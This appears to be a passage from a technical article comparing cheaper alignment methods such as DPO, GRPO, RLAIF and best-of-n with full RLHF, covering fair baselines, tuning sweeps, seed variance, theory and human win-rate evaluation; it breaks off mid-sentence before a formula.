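# Measuring whether a cheaper alignment method matches full RLHF: win rates, reward-model scores and how they mislead

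## What full RLHF is, and what a cheaper method leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train the model to give the kind of response people pick. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT, and other developers soon adopted it to turn raw text predictors into assistants. Because RLHF is expensive and awkward to run, researchers have proposed many cheaper substitutes, and the papers that introduce them often report that the substitute matches RLHF. The evidence is usually a win rate, which is how often judges prefer one model's responses to the other's, or a score from a reward model, which is a model that predicts people's choices. How well either number supports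 the claim depends on what RLHF does and which part of it the substitute leaves out.

### The three stages

A language model that has only been pretrained just continues text. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush and then continues with senators, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, answers the same words in two sentences and stops.

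The first part of that work is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect good responses and train the model to reproduce them token by token, which produces the SFT model. The InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 examples. But good demonstrations are slow to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer. According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, the next stage is needed because people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

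So the SFT model writes several responses to each prompt, and people say which they prefer. Developers then take a copy of the SFT model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

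Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Because the formula uses only the difference between rewards, adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, and a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards from the same model.

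Reinforcement learning comes last. The model in training is now called the policy, $\pi$, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a second, frozen copy serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training seeks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

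The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy. At 5 nats, a typical response from the policy is about $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates because its training data contained nothing like them.

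The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In small steps, it raises the probability of responses that score better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. To estimate the expected score, PPO trains an additional network, called the value network or critic, to predict the reward. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. "Full RLHF" means all three stages, though developers in production rarely run them just once and keep revising the preference data and the reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

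### Which cost each method cuts

Full RLHF is expensive for several reasons. People have to label the response pairs, and Lambert puts the data budgets that open research groups could not afford at $100,000 to $1 million. The reinforcement learning stage then uses four networks (policy, reference, reward and value) and generates new text throughout. A cheaper method removes one or more of these requirements.

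| Method | Human preference labels | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning | Value network | Extra work per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLHF with PPO | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Small curated dataset | no | no | no | no | none |
| DPO | yes | no | no | no | none |
| REINFORCE, GRPO | yes | yes | yes | no | none |
| Best-of-n | yes | yes | no | no | n responses, n scores |
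| Reward-guided decoding | yes | yes | no | no | scoring while writing |
| Prompting | no | no | no | no | a longer prompt |

RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, keeps the RLHF pipeline but uses a language model to do the labelling. Researchers have tested this directly against human labels. The labels become nearly free, but the policy may inherit the labelling model's biases. Using a small curated dataset is a more drastic saving, because training stops after SFT. The 2023 paper *LIMA: Less is More for Alignment* argued that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, so a small set of good examples is enough to teach it the right format. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but objects that these gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities. The dispute is partly about measurement,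 because a comparison based only on chat benchmarks would make the small dataset look like good value.

The value network is the easiest part to remove. REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm, works directly from the rewards of sampled responses. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and their advantages are −2, −1, 0 and +3 (GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation). GRPO keeps everything else, including the reward model. It is therefore a way to carry out the third stage of RLHF with less compute, and the claim that it matches PPO is more modest than the same claim about DPO.

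Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer can write instructions into the prompt, or use a reward model to steer the choice of words during generation (reward-guided decoding). Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. These methods shift compute from training to use. As an invented example, suppose a reinforcement learning run takes as much compute as generating 15 million responses. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per query, so after a million queries it has used as much extra compute as the training run, before counting the scoring. It therefore saves compute for a research prototype that handles few queries, but not for a product with millions of users.

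### How DPO does without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy straight on the preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution. For any reward $r$ it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting it back shows why. For each prompt, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled according to its reward. At $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

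The obstacle is $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one and is a sum over every possible response. Nobody can compute it for a language model. But solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Now put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and let $\Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response. The reward model's loss then becomes the DPO loss:

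$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

This is ordinary supervised training on a fixed file of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the change of variables does not reduce generality, because for every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, some policy represents it, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

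The proof concerns the best solution, which a real training run may not reach. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 4 nats and that of the rejected one falls by 6, the term inside $\sigma$ is 1.0 and the loss is 0.31. If the chosen response instead falls by 5 and the rejected one falls by 15, the loss is again 0.31. So DPO can reduce its loss while making the preferred response less likely. Lambert illustrates this known hazard in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, using a run on a one-billion-parameter model. DPO also trains only on the pairs in the file, whereas PPO keeps sampling and scoring new responses, and Lambert attributes a slightly lower performance ceiling for DPO to that limit.

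Many other methods resemble DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) changes the loss to curb overfitting, while ORPO and SimPO remove the reference model that DPO still needs. Lambert thinks the choice among them matters far less than the base model and the data. If he is right, a small gain that a paper credits to its algorithm may come from one of those instead.

### What developers use now

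Full RLHF as practised in 2022 is a fixed baseline for comparison, but leading developers have moved some way from it. Much of the effort now goes into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a test suite, without a preference model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference tuning entirely for such reasoning and agent work. GRPO is widely used in current training recipes, according to *WildTrace* (2026).

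Developers still use human preferences in training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes how Meta trained its on-device model by SFT, then distillation from a larger model, then reinforcement learning that used human feedback alongside automatic checkers and task success. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the conventional single-score reward model with the policy itself, which judged responses against written rubrics and needed few human annotations. DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialist models into one by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes responses and is corrected using the specialists' word-by-word probabilities.

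DPO is still used, mostly in open and smaller models. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from 2025, and calls DPO a path to a solid model but not to the best one. The one-billion-parameter model in *Limite 1B* (2026) had one pass of DPO between distillation and reinforcement learning. When DPO is one of several training steps like this, the finished model's quality is poor evidence that DPO alone could replace RLHF.

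### Three things "matches RLHF" can mean

A claim that a cheaper method matches RLHF may mean that it achieves as high a value of the RLHF objective, which is reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Testing this requires both the reward-model score and the KL divergence. For example, two policies may both average a reward of 3.0, with one at 5 nats from the reference model and the other at 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the objective is 2.5 for the first and 1.0 for the second, but the two would look equal in a paper that reported only the rewards.

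More often the claim is that people like the responses equally well. The win rate measures this as the share of prompts on which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers one model's response to the other's, usually with a tie as half a win. With 90 wins, 20 ties and 90 losses on 200 prompts, the win rate is 50%, which is what two equally liked models should score against each other on average. Doing well on the RLHF objective does not guarantee this result, because the reward model only approximates the preferences of the people whose judgments it was trained on. It isn't necessary either, since a well-prompted model might please people without any training on that objective.

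In the most demanding sense, matching full RLHF means that the two models behave equally well across situations, including rare requests, hostile users and subjects that the training prompts never covered. No single score measures this, so each kind of behaviour needs its own test. A win rate over everyday prompts gives little information about any of these behaviours.

Rafailov and colleagues made claims of the first two kinds. They reported that DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, where they could compare the reward each method achieved for a given KL. They also reported that DPO matched or improved response quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue, which is a claim about preference. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that larger-scale testing is still to be done and that the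 evidence on generalisation is only preliminary. The results therefore don't establish that the two methods produce the same behaviour across situations.

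## Building two models that can be compared fairly

A win rate compares two models, and it is evidence about the methods used to train them only if the models differ in nothing else. Published comparisons often fail to meet this condition, usually to RLHF's disadvantage. Researchers who propose a cheaper method must also build or borrow an RLHF baseline, and PPO performs badly when its settings are wrong. Much of the dispute since 2023 over whether DPO matches PPO has really been about how good the PPO models were.

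### What to hold equal

Both models should start from the same SFT checkpoint. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on a safety dataset, and the resulting model gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. When they added a round of SFT on safe responses from the same dataset before DPO, the figure rose to 71.8%. If only one method got that extra round, readers would wrongly attribute the 16-point gain to the method instead of the added SFT.

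The preference pairs should also match, which is easy to arrange. Matching prompts is harder because PPO can learn from prompts that nobody has labelled, while plain DPO cannot. In the DPO paper's summarisation test, PPO had extra unlabelled Reddit posts. Whether that is unfair depends on the claim. Researchers should give both methods the same prompts if they want to know which algorithm gets more out of a fixed set of labels. But if they are testing whether DPO can replace RLHF as developers run it, they should let PPO keep its extra prompts, since removing them weakens the baseline. Extra prompts can have a large effect. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) raised a model's accuracy on a maths benchmark from 46% to 62% by running PPO on prompts from that benchmark's own training set.

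Most comparisons go wrong at the tuning stage. A paper normally reports the best configuration it found for each method, so the method with more attempts gets a higher score. Part of that gain is real. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) added a $\beta$ setting to ASFT, a relative of DPO that originally had none, and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on a summarisation task by 43.4 points. Part of the gain can also be luck. If the settings made no difference and each measured win rate had random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 27 configurations would on average score about 4 points too high and the best of 3 about 1.7 points too high. The method with the larger sweep would therefore gain a 2.3-point advantage from luck alone. Researchers can remove the luck by choosing the configuration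 on one set of prompts and reporting results on another, but removing the rest of the advantage requires tuning both methods equally.

Decoding settings affect the result after training has ended. The sampling temperature controls how much randomness goes into each choice of word, and at 0 the model always takes the likeliest one. On Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time at temperature 0, and PPO 57%. At high temperatures PPO could sink to the level of the base model, while DPO held up much better. A comparison at temperature 1 would therefore show a far larger lead for DPO than one that let each model use its best temperature. (The paper's human study compared DPO at 0.25 with PPO at 0.)

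Each method also needs several training runs, because results can vary with the seed, which fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice with DPO, changing only the seed. The two models solved 16.45% and 12.43% of a set of maths problems. With one run per method, a team could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the algorithm.

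### The stand-in for PPO

The DPO paper's summarisation test met the first of these conditions, since DPO and PPO started from the same GPT-J SFT model, but its dialogue test did not. No standard SFT model existed for the dialogue task, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and ran DPO from there. For PPO they used a public model that someone else had trained on the same dataset. According to its file name, it had 6 billion parameters, about twice as many as the DPO model. None of the prompts and temperatures they tried made the PPO model beat the Pythia-2.8B base model, which had no preference training.

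In its dialogue experiment, "Direct Preference Optimization" replaced the PPO model with best-of-128 sampling from the fine-tuned model. The paper called this a rough proxy for PPO, arguing that both methods pursue the same reward and that the summarisation results supported the comparison. DPO did as well as best-of-128 or better.

That is a respectable result, because best-of-128 is a strong method, but it leaves the question about PPO open. Best-of-128 can only choose among responses that the fine-tuned model already writes, and on average its choice ranks in about the top 1% of them by reward. PPO changes the model itself, so it might do better or worse than best-of-128, depending on how well the run goes. The public model's failure shows only that one checkpoint was poor, and an RLHF model that does not clearly beat the model it was trained from is not a useful baseline.

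The paper's sentiment experiment also suggests that PPO was not fully optimised. The researchers knew the true reward and gave it to PPO directly in some runs, but DPO still achieved more reward at every level of KL divergence. DPO couldn't have beaten PPO if PPO had optimised the true reward perfectly, so those runs must have stopped short of the best policy for their own objective. This supports the paper's claim that DPO is easier to optimise, but it doesn't show how DPO would compare with a well-optimised PPO run.

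### PPO with better settings

Xu and colleagues asked why DPO did best on academic benchmarks when the most successful products, such as ChatGPT, used PPO. They concluded that DPO has a weakness of its own and that PPO needs settings that many implementations lack.

They showed the weakness with a prompt that has only three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a person preferred the first response to the second. If the policy gives the first response probability $a$ and the second $b$, the DPO loss is

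$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\Big(1 + \big(b/a\big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

This loss reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, however much probability the policy gives the third response. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO cannot learn the 10/90 policy, because the reference model never produces the third response, which makes the KL penalty infinite. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that every policy PPO can reach from a fully fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it.

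Real language models give every response some probability, so PPO's protection is only partial. Suppose the reference model gives the third response a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally. The bad policy is then about 6.0 nats from the reference model and the good one about 0.7. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts 0.60 points from the bad policy's reward and 0.07 from the good one's. The bad policy would still score higher under PPO's objective if the reward model, which has no data on the third response, scored it at least about 0.6 points above the first.

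Xu and colleagues also added three settings, one at a time. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, so that a few extreme rewards don't dominate the update. Large batches average each update over more responses than the 64 in the basic version. The third replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. The dialogue scores below come from a reward model that wasn't used in training, and the coding scores are the share of introductory problems that at least one of five generated programs solved.

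| Training | Dialogue, 7B model | Coding, 34B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% |

Iterative DPO repeats DPO on fresh responses from the model. On the coding problems it beats basic PPO by 16 points and loses to the final version of PPO by 10, so a researcher could conclude that either method is better, depending on which version of PPO they chose as the baseline. The settings hardly matter on dialogue, where basic PPO was already well ahead of ordinary DPO, which scored 0.611, and all three additions together raised PPO's score by only 0.012. Poor settings therefore explain much less about dialogue, the task on which the DPO paper had to use its stand-in.

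With all three settings in place, PPO also won the direct comparison on dialogue. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties, so PPO's win rate was 56% when ties count as half a win. On the safety dataset, iterative DPO gave safe responses 99.9% of the time and PPO 99.5%, but PPO's responses were much more helpful according to a separate scoring model (+1.69 against −2.96). On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the SFT model solved 15.2%, PPO solved 22.4%, and ordinary DPO solved none.

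The paper's abstract claims too much when it states that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory coding problems, while the SFT model solved 30.0%. The coding experiments also used real test cases as the reward, so they compared DPO with reinforcement learning on a nearly perfect signal rather than on a learned reward model. DPO's score of zero on CodeContests came from a model that had started at 15.2% and ended up writing meaningless fragments of code. That DPO run is an unusable baseline by the same standard that would rule out a public PPO model for failing to beat its base.

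### Data against algorithm

Ivison and colleagues held much more constant. They started every run from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model, Tülu 2, and used five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a DPO model directly, then trained a reward model on the same pairs and ran PPO with the same prompts. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's for all five datasets, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points, with a mean lead of 0.7.

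The choice of data mattered far more. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 training datasets. The highest score came from UltraFeedback, in which a language model rates each response on several separate qualities. PPO trained on Anthropic's dialogue data scored 57.9. Someone comparing those two published models would conclude that DPO was 3.1 points better, although PPO scored higher than DPO when both were trained on the same data, whether UltraFeedback or Anthropic's.

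The small average lead also hides differences between skills. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. It was also 2.3 points better on safety, but almost all of that lead came from one dataset, which consists of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. Training on those votes made models less safe under both algorithms, but the damage was smaller under PPO (a safety score of 79.4, against 67.3). On each of the other four datasets, the two algorithms' safety scores differed by less than a point. So the experiment gives little reason to think that PPO makes models safer in general, though PPO may be more robust to data that rewards unsafe answers.

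Researchers must also decide how good to make PPO's reward model. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion, PPO's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 53% to 58%, but its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The larger reward model might be too expensive for a comparison at equal cost, but a test of whether DPO matches the best RLHF available should include it.

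### Equal sweeps across many methods

A broader way to avoid an under-tuned baseline is to give every method the same tuning budget. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) did this for seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. It tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm, or 27 combinations per task. All the models had 2 billion parameters, and the tasks were Reddit summarization and dialogue from Anthropic's data. The top group consisted of DPO, IPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-n cloning. Best-of-n cloning trains the model to imitate the best of its own samples, so it avoids the extra computation that best-of-n needs for each query.

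PPO won 54% to 59% of comparisons against the SFT model, below DPO at 62% to 69% and GRPO at 63% to 75%. But the ranking depends on the task. On dialogue, IPO won only 48% to 51%, no better than the SFT model, and PPO beat both IPO and best-of-n cloning. The comparisons used 200 prompts and a model judge that was right about 70% of the time.

The equal budget did not remove every inequality. This study used online DPO, which kept collecting new preferences on the model's own responses during training. This fixes the main weakness Xu and colleagues had identified, but brings back much of the generation and labelling that DPO was meant to avoid, so its success can't show that offline DPO, which trains once on a fixed dataset, does as well.

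The 27 combinations tested for PPO varied the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, but not batch size or advantage normalisation, which had determined success or failure in the coding experiments a year earlier. For many algorithms, the best learning rate was the lowest one in the sweep, so a lower one might have been better. The study is good evidence that a team with a modest tuning budget will do better with one of the simpler methods, but weaker evidence about how PPO performs when experts tune it.

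### Rankings that change with scale

All of these runs used one model size. Li tested whether a ranking at one size holds at another, with about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and the main measure was accuracy on the GSM8K test. The table shows results for SFT and four preference methods, including KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each response. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible scoring allows it anywhere in the response.

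| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

By the strict score, SimPO was the worst of the five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, while SFT fell from first to last. Li advises validating a method at the model size where it will be used, which seems right whatever caused the reversal.

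Formatting was a large part of the cause. Under the flexible score, SimPO falls to fourth of five at 7 billion parameters, four points behind DPO. SimPO had learned to put its answers in the expected format, while SFT lost nearly four points on correct answers in the wrong format. The 7B models were also trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, while the smaller models in the table had all their weights trained. Li tested the effect of this difference at 3 billion parameters and found almost none, but did not have the hardware to test it at 7 billion.

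In a separate experiment, Li trained the original DPO and 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. No variant was significantly better than the original, and SimPO was significantly worse. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one false positive is likely by chance, so Li lowered the threshold to 0.26%. The best variant, ORPO, beat DPO by 4.1 points, but its p-value of 1.3% missed that threshold. A gain that large would matter to a developer if it were real, so the experiment doesn't rule out that some variants are usefully better. Some might also have improved with tuning, since each ran on its published default settings. The experiment does make small improvements claimed from a single run hard to believe.

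The study found a bug that probably affects other work too. The component that shuffles training examples in PyTorch, the software library Li used, defaults to seed 0 unless the programmer passes another seed, and Li's code didn't pass one. Runs with different seeds therefore saw the same examples in the same order and produced identical models. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% on all three seeds, which looks like perfect reliability. After Li fixed the bug, the three runs scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. Li repeated the affected runs at 1.5 billion parameters and several at 3 billion, and the rankings held. The 7B results predate the fix, so each one is in effect a single run.

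Li's experiments included GRPO but no PPO runs, and the preference pairs reflected correct answers to maths problems more than human taste. They are most useful as a warning that rankings of methods can change. So is the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which compared eight DPO-type methods and had no RLHF model. They gave every method a separate SFT stage, a $\beta$ setting and a sweep of at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. ORPO and ASFT had originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage. Separating the stages raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%.

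After this treatment most of the differences shrank. The one that remained, between pairwise and pointwise methods, had received little attention before. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, which train on the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. The other four are pointwise methods, which separately make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on a benchmark of hard prompts, and the pointwise ones won 13.5% to 17.3%. With 3-billion-parameter models, the two groups were hard to tell apart. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won over 90% of comparisons, which left almost no room for differences between them.

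### When theory predicts a tie

Theory helps to explain why some tests show a difference between the methods and others don't. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) shows that RLHF, which trains a separate reward model, produces the same policy as DPO if optimisation is exact, there is no reference model, and the reward models and policies can express exactly the same set of reward functions.

Real systems rarely fit this description. InstructGPT, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens with unlimited data when one or both models cannot represent the right answer.

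| Reward model can fit the true reward | Policy can fit the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | tie |
| yes | no | RLHF at least as good, sometimes better |
| no | yes | DPO at least as good, sometimes better |
| no | no | either can win |

In the second case, RLHF still learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy the model can represent. DPO finds the policy that best fits the recorded preferences, which may not be the one with the highest reward. In the third case, RLHF inherits the reward model's errors, while DPO avoids them because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

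RLHF can have a further advantage when data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which a response has $d$ features but only $k$ of them affect its quality. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter and we ignore constants, 20,000 comparisons give 0.5 for DPO and 0.07 for the reward model, which clearly favors RLHF. With 2 million comparisons, the values are 0.005 and 0.007, and the bounds no longer show which method has the lower error. A test with many comparisons could therefore find a tie that would not hold for a team with few.

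The range of responses in the data matters as well as the quantity. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the preference data cover the whole range of responses a policy might give. Online RLHF needs coverage only near the reference model, because it samples from the policy during training and can measure and penalise its drift. In the three-response example, the third response is missing from the data, and the DPO loss does not restrain it. More labels of the same kind would not help. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) finds that even with unlimited comparisons, DPO's result depends on which responses they include. It also questions whether a fixed dataset can cover enough for the strongest models.

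Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods pursue the same objective only if RLHF's best policy makes the preferred response the likelier one in every pair. A poor starting model can break this condition. Suppose the preferred response has a true reward 0.5 higher than the rejected one and $\beta$ is 0.1. RLHF's best policy then multiplies the preferred response's odds against the rejected one by $e^{5} \approx 148$. If the reference model made the rejected response 1,000 times as likely, it remains the likelier of the two even after perfect training. The claim that the objectives then differ seems too strong, because the formula behind DPO holds for these pairs too, and RLHF's own best policy also favours the rejected response. But Yang and colleagues are right to warn that, from a poor starting model, the DPO loss can fall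 steadily while the policy still favours responses that people rejected.

A fair comparison should therefore include conditions in which these theories allow the methods to differ. Researchers can vary the number of labels and the size of the reward model, and test on prompts unlike those in the preference data. The test also has to measure something that training changed, or almost any two methods will look equal. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, the five methods and a version of GRPO differed widely on the maths problems that training targeted, but on general reasoning benchmarks all six scored within half a point of one another and of the untrained model.

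Rafailov and colleagues ran one suitable test in 2023, when they had the models trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time at temperature 0, compared with 26% for PPO's. The coverage results suggest, if anything, that PPO should do better on unfamiliar material. Either that advantage is too small to matter in summarisation or the PPO model was weak. Finding out which would require a second, better-tuned PPO run.

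## Asking people which response is better

The most direct way to find out whether people like two comparable models equally is to show them responses from both and ask which they prefer. Model judges and reward models are cheaper substitutes for this test. But human comparisons have weaknesses too, because researchers must choose the prompts, the raters and the rules for ties, and any of these choices can change the win rate by more than the difference they hope to measure.

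### How to run a comparison

Researchers start with prompts that were not in either model's training data and that nobody used to pick settings or checkpoints. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took theirs from test sets reserved for this purpose. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, were less strict. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, but they reported "significant contact" between the groups, which led to visible similarities in the data. LIMA may therefore do better on those test prompts than on prompts written by people outside the team.

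Each model writes a response to each prompt, and raters compare the responses without knowing which model wrote which. The left-right order should be random, because a rater who can't decide may lean towards one side of the screen. Suppose raters can't decide on half the prompts and pick the left-hand response for 60% of those. A model that always appears on the left will then win 55% of comparisons against an equally good rival. *DARC* (2026) randomizes the left-right order separately for each rater and each comparison. It also shows raters the prompts in different orders, so that they don't all reach the same prompts when they are tired.

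Formatting can reveal which model wrote a response even when the model's name is hidden. Lee and colleagues noticed that their reinforcement learning models often ended summaries with stray full stops or spaces, so they removed these automatically before rating. This kept raters focused on the content, but they judged slightly cleaner text than the models had produced.

The instructions to raters define what "better" means. Zhou and colleagues asked raters to imagine the question was their own and to choose the answer that best satisfied their needs. For *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, raters first scored each response from 1 to 5 and then chose among five options, from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". The ranking of models was the same with or without the finer scale, but the scale made raters more confident in their choices.

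*JudgmentBench* (2026) gives a reason to have people compare responses directly rather than average separate scores. The study used responses whose relative quality was known in advance, and people ordered them correctly more often by comparing them than by scoring them against a rubric. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage was 7 to 19 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues did not allow ties, while the other two protocols did. A forced choice can bring out slight preferences, but it hides how often raters saw no difference. A 50% win rate could then come from raters with strong but evenly divided preferences, or from raters who guessed every time.

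Readers also need to know who the raters were. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), a study of interfaces that language models design, describes its raters in full. The 428 raters earned $16 an hour, lived in the United States, spoke English natively, held at least a bachelor's degree and used chatbots regularly. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. These details let readers see that the raters may not share the tastes of a product's users elsewhere.

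To catch careless raters, researchers can slip in comparisons where one response is plainly nonsense. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the people who agreed most in a screening round, which may have removed people with unusual but sincere tastes. It isn't clear that such filtering helps. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which produced the summary comparisons that Lee and colleagues later used, reports no benefit from leaving out workers with low agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the source of Anthropic's dialogue data, reports that the usual method of checking workers against a set of trusted labels did not adapt well to open-ended conversation.

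### What rater agreement tells a reader

Even careful raters disagree. In the 2020 summarisation study, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They agreed on about 80% of pairs that set a model's summary against a human-written one, but on only about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy. Similar models write similar responses, so a test of whether two methods match will tend to resemble the harder, same-policy case.

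This matters because random error pulls a win rate towards 50%. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each rater independently finds it with probability $a$. If one model truly deserves to win a share $w$ of comparisons, the measured win rate is

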